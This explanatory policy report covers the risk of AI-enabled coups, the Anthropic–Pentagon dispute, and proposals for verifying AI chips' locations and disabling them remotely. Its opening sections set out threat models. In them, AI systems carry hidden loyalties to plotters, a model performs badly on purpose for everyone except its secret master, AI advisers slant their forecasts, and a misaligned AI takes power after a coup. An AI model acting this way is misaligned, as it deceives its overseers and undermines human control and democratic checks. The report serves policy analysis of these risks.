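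Davidson suggests that such a plan could succeed with only 10% of military AI systems secretly loyal to the plotters, if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designing military AI to stay neutral therefore doesn't prevent a coup and may help one.

Only someone who controls a very large training run, and the compute it requires, can put a hidden loyalty into a frontier model. The distribution of compute also affects who could find that loyalty. If one project is far ahead, outside auditors have only weaker AI for inspecting its models, and the project's own auditing AI may share the loyalty. Several projects of similar capability could check one another's systems.

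### Exclusive access to powerful AI

The third risk factor is that a few people could have AI far better than anyone else's. They might use it to hack military robots, to design weapons that automated factories build in secret, or to find legal ways around the limits on their power. Forethought thinks one project's AI could eventually do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If opponents had similar AI, they could fix flaws in the robots' software first and prepare for the legal manoeuvres.

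Extra chips help a project gain and keep this kind of lead. Giving outsiders access to the same model would only partly solve the problem. If a president's staff could run a thousand copies for every one available to Congress, they could search a thousand times as many laws for loopholes. Forethought warns that many people may have access to a model but lack the compute needed to get the most from it.

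Each risk factor makes the others worse. A head of state with exclusive access to advanced AI could ask it how to get obedient robots into the army. A model with a hidden loyalty could perform badly for everyone except the person it secretly serves, who would then have exclusive access to its full abilities without anyone else knowing.

### Few projects, or few people inside each

Access to the best AI can become concentrated because fewer projects are developing it or because fewer people within each project can use it. Rising costs, faster AI research or a government decision to merge projects could leave fewer at the frontier. Inside a project, managers might restrict a dangerous model to a few people, or replace the researchers who used to work with it. If there were five projects and only their chief executives had full access, five people would have full access to the best AI. A single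 national project could in principle give access to more people than that, including legislators, judges and outside auditors.

Chip export controls don't take chips from American developers, so an American president or executive attempting a coup would still face the same domestic companies with comparable AI. But the controls could indirectly make a coup in the United States more dangerous. Chinese open-weight models give people outside the leading companies capable AI that no American official or executive can withdraw. If the controls set Chinese developers back, opponents of a coup might have to rely on weaker AI. A larger American lead would also raise the stakes. Forethought warns that whoever seized power in the leading country might go on to control the rest of the world.

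A single national project would make it much easier for a few people to seize power than an export ban would. The government and armed forces would depend on one supplier, with no equally capable outsider to inspect its systems. Forethought accepts that such a project could reduce racing and protect models from theft, but still advises governments to avoid one unless they need it to reduce other risks.

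### A company leader, a head of government, or both

Forethought thinks company leaders, heads of state and military officials are most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. The table compares company leaders with heads of state and shows what they could do together.

| Who | Main advantage | Main obstacle | Possible route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader | Controls training and sees new models first | Has no lawful command over soldiers or police | Hidden loyalties in military AI, hacking, or a private robot force |
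| Head of government | Commands the armed forces and may have emergency powers | Depends on companies for AI and faces courts and a legislature | Military AI that obeys the leader first, or gradual removal of checks |
| Both together | Combine legal authority with control of training | Must trust each other | A central project with little outside oversight |

Companies and governments normally limit each other's power. A government can investigate a company or break it up, and a company can refuse to build what a government wants. An alliance between them removes both limits, though it may be unstable, since either partner could use the AI against the other. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a national AI project secretly makes the army's systems loyal to himself and then surrounds the White House with robots.

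Hadshar imagines a quieter seizure of power, in which a council of officials and executives runs all American AI development. One company has only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the AI that advises the council. Over several years, its executives get their way without force, through the AI's slightly biased forecasts and recommendations.

Measures that make it harder for one group to seize power can make it easier for another. For example, Hadshar notes that more government oversight of AI companies could hinder a power grab by an executive but help one by officials.

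### Claude Mythos and exclusive access for safety

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because the model was so good at hacking. The organisations used it to find and repair flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access. The order also cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it.

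This was close to Forethought's recommendation to give powerful hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems. But it also let one company decide who could use the best hacking AI, without any change in the law or bad intentions. A government or company that wanted exclusive access for worse reasons could give the same explanation, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

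Many organisations used Mythos, so it was still far from being under one person's control. The restriction was also brief. In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon shows how a government can pressure a developer. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove its restrictions on lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

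On 24 February 2026, according to the court's order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its models without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security. When the company refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic.

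Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under one of them, along with the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Four weeks later an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that heavily restricted models might shut down during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

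At a hearing in May, the two judges in that majority had doubted whether a court could second-guess Hegseth on such risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If other judges defer similarly, courts will be a weaker check on a government that says national security is at stake.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling lets the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

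Supporters of the Pentagon worry instead about companies controlling how the military uses AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of critical military AI should not keep control over lawful uses. Voters can't remove a chief executive, so a company's veto over the military would also be power without much accountability. This argument is weaker where the law has not caught up with what AI can do, which Anthropic said is the case for surveillance.

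Anthropic had less control over the Pentagon's use of Claude than a veto would have given it. The court found that the two restrictions existed only in contracts. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it might never have known if an official had broken the agreement. It also couldn't change a model or shut it down once the Pentagon had it.

The dispute also suggests that having more developers does not always mean more checks on government. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If each company independently had a 50% chance of refusing an improper demand, a government with one possible supplier would be refused half the time, but a government with five would be refused by all of them only about 3% of the time. Having several developers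 makes it easier for someone to detect or resist a misuse of AI, but a single developer's refusal is less likely to prevent it.

This dispute is only limited evidence about coups, because it was over the terms of a contract and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. It does show that a government may try to damage a developer that refuses its terms, and that the courts may take months to decide whether this was legal.

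### Slower ways to concentrate power

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Governments now depend on workers, who pay taxes and can strike. If AI did most of the work, more income would go to the owners of AI and chips, and governments might get most of their revenue from a few companies. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or mineral revenue become less accountable to their citizens. People would still be able to vote, but Hadshar worries that change could be too fast for elections every few years to have much influence.

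How much chip owners profit from AI depends on competition. If many companies sell similar AI, they have to cut prices, and their customers keep much of the benefit. If only a few companies have enough chips to compete, they can keep more of the benefit as profit and spend some of that money on political influence. Hadshar suggests that AI could help them tailor a lobbying campaign to each member of Congress, including offers of help with re-election.

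People may also come to depend on AI to understand events that move too fast for them. AI advisers might favour the companies that built them, either because they were deliberately trained to or because nobody checked for bias. Voters could then fail to notice that power was shifting, or believe the shift was good for them. Hadshar says researchers have studied this route less than the others, and doubts it would be enough by itself.

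These changes could happen legally and without any order that a soldier or official could refuse. They could also make a coup easier, because citizens whose labour nobody needs can't stop a new ruler by going on strike.

### How likely a seizure of power is

Forethought calls the risk of an AI-enabled coup "alarmingly high" but gives no number, and thinks countermeasures could make it very low. Hadshar considers extreme concentration of power likely enough to be very concerning but "far from guaranteed". Both are the authors' own judgments, and Hadshar worked on both, so they are not independent. Hadshar also cites AI researchers' forecast of a 50% chance that AI will be able to do every human task by 2047. That forecast is about technology, and a coup would also require someone willing to attempt one and institutions too weak to stop it.

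Hadshar gives several reasons why power might stay widely shared. Automated research may not give any developer a large lead, and competition may keep giving everyone better models. People who hold power today, including voters and the press, will also try to keep it. Fear that a misaligned AI could turn on them might discourage plotters. Forethought finds this less reassuring, because a plotter might not realise that the AI was misaligned. Such a coup could succeed at first, until the AI took power for itself.

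Divided institutions are a strong defence for now. A plotter in the United States would have to overcome or paralyse Congress, the courts, the states and several armed services. This protection weakens if they all rely on the same AI. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the AI system that most of the military uses for advice and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded. Plotters used to capture radio stations for the same purpose, but in this scenario each person gets the message from an adviser they trust.

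Employees might refuse to help their company's leaders seize power. When Anthropic sued the Pentagon, employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This shows that some AI workers will publicly oppose government pressure on a developer, but not that they would disobey their own managers, and OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon anyway. Employees will also have less influence as AI takes over their work, which has already begun at Anthropic.

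The need for physical force may be the most important limit. Software can't occupy a parliament, and the factories needed to build an army of robots would be hard to hide. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production, but it accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Until then, anyone planning a military coup would still need soldiers, and AI could help mainly by deceiving them or disabling their equipment.

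An executive coup needs much less force. The leader already holds office, and the work is largely surveillance, legal argument, propaganda and administration, which AI could take over long before it could replace infantry. An elected leader who uses AI to remove checks on their power one at a time is therefore a more immediate danger than a company chief executive with a private robot army.

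## How a chip's location can be checked from afar

Export controls can limit who holds AI chips only if someone knows where the chips are, and the US government often doesn't know after they are sold. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that each of these sales gives smugglers an opportunity. Location verification, or checking that a chip is where its owner says it is, could remove some of these opportunities. Whoever runs the checks would also learn a good deal about other countries' data centers.

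### Timing a reply

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number that nobody could have predicted. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer stored inside it, and sends the result back. The server checks the signature to see which chip answered, and measures how long the exchange took. Because the signal had to go there and back, the chip can be no further away than

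*d* = *v* × *t* / 2,

where *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the round-trip time.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,000 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. Any reply that takes less than 26 milliseconds rules Shenzhen out. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 km away, so it might be in Shenzhen, or in Malaysia on a slow connection.

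An owner can delay a reply to make a chip look further away than it is, but can't make the reply arrive before the signal has covered the distance. This helps the regulator, because a smuggler wants a chip in China to look close to Singapore. Routing the reply through a relay in another country only adds to the delay. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a cautious regulator could use that speed in the calculation instead. The 10-millisecond reply would then put the chip within 1,500 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

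Brass and Aarne (2024) proposed this method for export controls in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They distinguish finding a chip that could be anywhere from showing that it is outside a restricted country. The second task is much easier and is the one that matters for smuggling.

In a later design with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, each landmark sends about 20 pings and keeps the fastest reply, because congestion can only slow a signal down. Combining the distances from several landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be. An AI chip usually can't run the exchange by itself, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays the messages, and the system has to stop that processor from copying the key. The operator repeats the test over hours or days and reports a chip only if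 the suspicious results persist.

Real cables don't run straight, so most replies take longer than the formula's minimum. Landmarks can allow for this by pinging one another across known distances and measuring how far a signal normally travels in a given time. A 10-millisecond reply might then place the chip within, say, 600 km instead of 1,000. The smaller figure is more useful but less secure, because an owner with an unusually fast private line could beat it, whereas nobody can beat the physical limit.

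Researchers have located computers in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks. CSET puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but less reliable near a border. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, and a signal can cross it and return in only 1.3 milliseconds, so verifying that chips are in Taiwan would require many landmarks close to the data centers there.

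### Satellites, inspectors and records

Satellite positioning is far more precise than pings but much easier to fake. The table compares the main options, with accuracy figures from Brass and Aarne for the first three.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | Position to within 3 to 100 metres | Signals are weak inside data centers, and cheap equipment can imitate them |
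| Nearby wireless and internet networks | Position to within 50 to 500 metres in cities | Relies on public networks that an owner can manipulate |
| Pings | Position to within 10 to 1,000 km | Needs a working connection and a key that stays secret |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are in the building that day | Every check needs a visit, and the owner has to let the inspector in |
| Inventory records | Where the owner says the chips are | Depends on the owner's honesty |

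Inspections and records also work best together. Nvidia's auditors could tell they hadn't found all of Megaspeed's chips only because they knew how many to look for. A ping system would need a similar register of where each chip belongs, because a reply from Malaysia proves little without one.

### CSET's assessment

The fullest study of these options is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They judged each method by whether outsiders can verify its results, how accurate and secure it is, and how easy it is to repeat. Only pings and physical inspections passed. Video inspections, inspections by mail and inventory software were not secure enough.

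CSET compared the two methods that passed, pings and inspections, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET therefore favours a central ping system, with inspectors to follow up its leads. CSET would let companies choose their own method at first, so that the industry could test several, and leave the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) free to require one later. A single organisation would keep track of each chip's intended location, however often the chip changed hands.

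CSET judges that the system would be feasible at a "non-trivial" cost and would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also thinks the system's serious limits have had too little attention.

Brass and Aarne were more optimistic about the price, and thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. For the landmarks alone, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a much higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. CSET's design needs 39 to 500 servers, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, an essay that opposes the idea. At $25,000 each, they would cost about $1 million to $12.5 million a year.

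Security accounts for part of the difference. CSET found that signing replies in ordinary software was the cheapest option but the least secure, and preferred to build the signing into firmware, the low-level code that controls a chip. Dedicated hardware would be more secure still, but would not help with chips already in use. Whichever estimate is right, the servers would cost little compared with the trade they would monitor. The highest estimate is 0.5% of the $2.5 billion of hardware in the Supermicro smuggling case, so the system's price matters less than what it can detect.

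### What pings miss

The distance check locates whatever holds the key, which may not be the chip. Some controlled chips lack a secure area to protect a key, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, and identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests.

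A smuggler can also leave a chip disconnected from the landmarks. A missing reply may mean something is wrong, but it doesn't reveal where the chip is, and honest owners' chips will sometimes fail to reply too, because of repairs, power cuts or strict firewalls. The value of a missing reply depends on how often that happens. Suppose there are a million tracked chips abroad, smugglers have 50,000 of them, and none of those reply. If 2% of the honest owners' chips also fail to reply in a given month, that adds 19,000, and 72% of the chips that don't reply are smuggled. If 10% fail, the share drops to 34%, and investigators spend most of their time on chips that were never smuggled. This is why CSET describes the results as leads and wants inspectors to follow them up.

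A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might run services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by a middleman with ties to China. Pings would give the same result in both cases. By ChinaTalk's central estimates, smuggled chips make up only about a sixth of the compute that Chinese companies use, so even a perfect tracking system would leave most of that compute in place.

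### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location verification a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a House version. The original bill gave the industry 180 days, while the House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Any covered chip sent to or moved within a foreign country would then need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it.

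A chip security mechanism needn't be part of the chip. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate of the committee version, lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. Commerce would choose among them. CBO expects the work to require ten more BIS employees and cost $12 million through 2031. It also expects BIS to refuse more licences as a result.

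In June, Huizenga offered a revised text for the House defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Under it, Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and issue final rules within a year. The committee version required Commerce to secure chips "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version would require only what is consistent with the recommendations in Commerce's own report, so the department could largely decide how strict the rule is. Commerce would review the mechanisms after two years and could take up to two more to require better ones. If the bill becomes law this month, the first upgrade might not come until the end of 2030.

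Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that these deadlines are far too long for the speed of AI progress. Rehman also criticises the bill's call for "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips into or out of a building beforehand. Commerce could fix both problems by acting early and sending inspectors unannounced, but the bill doesn't require it to. A year does seem long enough to start, since Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describes a range of methods that governments could introduce in about that time.

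One of Huizenga's options favours American owners. A company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, could periodically certify that it still securely controlled all its chips. A foreign owner could do the same only if Commerce judged it reliable. Microsoft might account for the chips in a Malaysian data center with a signed statement, while a local competitor had to accept pings or inspectors. The November rule on rented chips makes a similar distinction between American and foreign buyers in five countries.

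But the bill could also spread chips more widely. The findings in the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) say better detection could allow larger and simpler shipments to international partners, and Huizenga's text directs the Commerce Department to recommend ways to relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms. Brass and Aarne hoped for the same result. If officials could see that chips stayed in Malaysia, they would have less reason to restrict sales to the whole country.

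The act is one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders plan to include in the annual defense bill, so its final wording may differ from both versions. The R Street Institute complains that this route has limited debate over what it considers a new kind of export control.

### Industry's objections and Nvidia's tool

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request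 for confirmation.

Foster cosponsors the bill, so he has a reason to remember the conversation that way, but there is better evidence than his memory. Foster, a former physicist who has designed computer chips, said in 2025 that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts agreed, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s that used rented Google servers as landmarks. The association also represents companies whose chips may lack these features, so some of them could find a requirement much harder to meet than Nvidia would.

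By December 2025 Nvidia had built its own location tool. It estimated which country a chip was in from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and customers could choose whether to install it, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Nvidia Develops Location-Tracking Tech to Combat AI Chip Smuggling* (2025). In November 2026 the company began to remove that choice. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to have official partner status. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States.

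The announcement, which gave no start date, came a week after the US government blacklisted Megaspeed, the kind of company the requirement covers. Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 chips so far, equal to less than 2% of the number Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The requirement also seems to leave out foreign buyers that aren't cloud companies. Grunewald told Transformer that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor, which imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. A company set up for that purpose has no reason to register as a neocloud or keep Nvidia's software running.

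Even so, the requirement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, because Nvidia would be unlikely to impose it on customers worldwide if the tool didn't work at all.

The R Street Institute worries most about security. The part of a chip that would sign location replies exists to protect customers' data, and the institute argues that giving it a new line of communication would create a weakness hackers could exploit. The landmark servers would also be a target, because they would be connected to every chip they tracked. Software experts told Reuters that location checks need not make chips less secure, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Both could be right, because a safe design is possible but a hurried or careless one could do damage.

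### Who receives the data

A single ping shows which chip answered, roughly where it is and that it is switched on, but not what it is computing. Combining the replies of thousands of chips with a register of their owners reveals much more. If 20,000 H100s began to answer from the same place, an observer could infer that someone had a cluster big enough to train a model like GPT-4. Brass and Aarne list detecting large clusters among the uses of their method.

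Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department keep such a register, recording the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. The department could require anyone involved in making, selling or guarding the chips to supply the information. American officials would then have a regularly updated picture of most other countries' AI capacity, perhaps a better one than those countries' own governments had. The act wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, so foreign governments would learn nothing about American data centers in return.

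Brass and Aarne say their method doesn't allow invasive monitoring, because it only lets owners prove where their chips are. That is true as long as owners are free to refuse, but under the act, an owner who refused could lose access to the chips.

Nvidia may learn more than the chips' location. Modern Diplomacy reports that Fleet Intelligence began as a tool for monitoring the health and performance of large numbers of chips, and that location was added later. If Nvidia could see how hard each customer's chips were working, it would have a good idea of which customers would soon need more and which cloud companies were struggling. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them, which suggests that customers would show BIS the results. But the 2025 version used Nvidia's servers to take its measurements.

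This also gives Nvidia a conflict of interest, since a company that reports smuggling may lose sales. CSET therefore recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks. The operator could report only failed checks, which would follow Sastry and colleagues' advice to reveal only whether someone has complied. Huizenga's text allows for reports of failed checks, but also for the full register.

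Other countries may object to either arrangement. Some have laws that require certain data to stay within their borders, and Huizenga's text requires Commerce to explain how the rules would work there. China's cybersecurity agency has already questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology, and Transformer reports the fear that customers might turn to Huawei. For now, Huawei can't meet demand even in China, so most customers have no alternative. In the long run, governments that dislike being monitored have another reason to fund their own chips.

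Some of the distrust comes from the suspicion that a chip that can report its location could also accept remote commands. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches, but the wording in Huizenga's version is weaker. It says that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a certain area. It leaves Commerce's other powers unchanged and doesn't prohibit Commerce from using them to require either.

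## Who could switch chips off remotely

A chip that only reports its location keeps working wherever it is, but remote disable lets an outside party stop a chip or withhold permission for it to run. People arguing about "kill switches" often confuse four different powers, which the table separates.

| Power | What exists now | What people propose | Who has it, or would have it |
|---|---|---|---|
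| Knowing where a chip is | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and visits to customers | Location checks as a legal duty | Nvidia and the owner now; perhaps an independent body |
| Refusing it updates | Chips that accept only their maker's firmware | Chips that stop if their firmware is out of date | The chipmaker now; perhaps several states |
| Letting its permission expire | No known version on AI chips | Licences that run out and need renewal | A chipmaker, a regulator or several states |
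| Stopping it at once | Cloud companies can suspend customers, and operators can cut the power | An off-switch inside the chip | The chip's owner or operator now; perhaps a government |

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Neither these visits nor Fleet Intelligence can stop a chip from working.

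Withholding firmware updates gives Nvidia little power over its chips today. An H100 starts only if Nvidia has signed its firmware, so Nvidia could deny a customer new versions, but the chip would keep running on the old one, with any flaws unfixed. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a security module that would block the chip unless its firmware is current. Whoever signs the updates could then stop the chip by withholding them.

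A cloud company can stop a customer's work at once by closing the account. But the customer can move to a cloud in another country, and closing an account doesn't affect privately owned chips, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out. A government can also have an operator unplug a data center, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that outsiders could confirm the shutdown from the site's power use. Neither method works on smuggled chips in an unknown place. Petrie (2025) writes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an off signal wouldn't work reliably on them either, since the smuggler can disconnect the chips and shield them from radio. Designers therefore favour chips that stop working unless they keep receiving permission.

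### How an expiring licence works

CNAS and RAND proposed expiring licences in January 2024. CNAS compared them to the licence keys that unlock commercial software. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that chipmakers could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, has its own serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs it with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one.

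1. When the chip starts up, or has spent its last licence, it looks for a new one.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature is genuine.
3. It records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowed cycles to a counter.
4. The counter falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops computing until its owner supplies another licence.

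The owner can carry the file to the chip on a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection, which is why the method is also known as offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a gentler version, in which a chip would keep running at reduced capacity after its licence ran out.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. An H100 runs at a little under 2 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last about six days of constant use. If owners renewed at evenly spread times, a regulator who stopped signing licences would halt half the chips within three days and all of them within six. Shorter licences would halt chips sooner, but then a brief network failure could also stop honest owners' chips. Owners might also stockpile licences to keep their chips running after a regulator refuses to renew, so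 Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

### How close the technology is

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a chipmaker could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. CNAS expected leading companies to need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate protection against physical attack. According to Fist (2024), the Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril Security gave an early demonstration in November 2023, using the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. Controlling access to a model is easier than locking a chip against its owner.

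Designs have since advanced more than public testing has. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described enforcement inside the chip as largely theoretical. The main difficulty is that the owner has the chip and can attack it in private. A firmware lock may have a single weak point, and a skilled attacker needs to find it only once.

Petrie's 2025 design spreads the lock across the chip in thousands of small circuits. Each circuit controls an essential operation, such as addition or passing data along, and starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. The circuit then produces a random number and waits for a licence signed for that number, so an old licence won't work. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the parts they control. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would need 400 million,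 or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie aims to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking chips in bulk, but a state attacking openly would be harder to stop.

Chips already in use don't have such locks. If the world's stock of compute kept tripling each year and every new chip had a lock, locked chips would provide two-thirds of the total after one year and eight-ninths after two. But Huawei would have no reason to build in a lock that the US government could control.

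### What one government could do with the key

Export controls restrict only future deliveries. If one government held the licence key, it could also switch off chips it had allowed a buyer to import years earlier.

Whoever holds the key to the chips' licences might use it to enforce a safety agreement. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls expiring licences a "pause button" that a government or international body could press after the hardware is in use. For example, if a developer found that a common training method produced dangerous AI, the regulator could stop renewing licences for the largest clusters while researchers studied the problem. To keep a pause from becoming permanent or selective, the law could define what justifies one and require fresh approval after a set time. Rules built into the chips could also block only large training runs, so that hospitals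 and small companies are not affected.

The US government could use the same key to punish an ally. Suppose the Netherlands refused to follow American policy on ASML's exports, and the US let the licences of chips in Dutch data centers lapse. Dutch companies would lose most of their AI services within a week. American law offers them little protection, since the 2018 export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies. A technical safeguard would be stronger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so a chip would stop only if all of those states refused. If the European Union held a key, it could keep Dutch chips running without American approval. But a country that broke a safety agreement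 could also keep its chips running if just one keyholder was friendly to it.

A government could also use the key against a domestic opponent. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic lost government business but could still train and sell its models. If the administration had controlled the licences for the chips Anthropic rents, it could have stopped both. Export law gives the Commerce Department no obvious power over chips that stay in the United States, but chipmakers would probably put the same lock in the chips they sell at home. A new law or an emergency order could then be enough to let the government use it.

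The US Constitution forbids the government to punish a company for its speech, and Judge Lin relied on this when she ruled for Anthropic. But her judgment came six months after Hegseth's ultimatum, and a licence might last only six days. Courts can issue temporary orders much faster, though officials would still have to obey them and sign the renewals. A government that wants to close a data center by force has to send people, who may refuse to go, but it can let licences expire by doing nothing. A law could instead make renewal automatic unless a court approved a refusal in advance.

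In the worst case, whoever held the key could renew their own chips and let everyone else's stop working. They would then have exclusive access to powerful AI without having built a better model. Forethought identifies this kind of access as one of the main dangers in its account of AI-enabled coups. A handful of officials with the key could create it in a week.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow basic computing, including work in small clusters and running models that the authorities had once approved as safe. This guarantee would protect most users from a complete shutdown, but not a frontier developer that needs a large cluster. It would also be very hard to build into early versions.

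### The H20 dispute

Particle.news' *Nvidia Rejects Kill Switch and Backdoor Mandates for AI Chips* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia in late July 2025 over alleged security risks in the export-compliant H20 chip. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the agency demanded documents about what it said was a backdoor, a hidden way into the chip.

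Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied on 5 August in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The post also rejected proposals from American policymakers to require such features. Reber had once been a US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), so Chinese regulators may have doubted his assurance.

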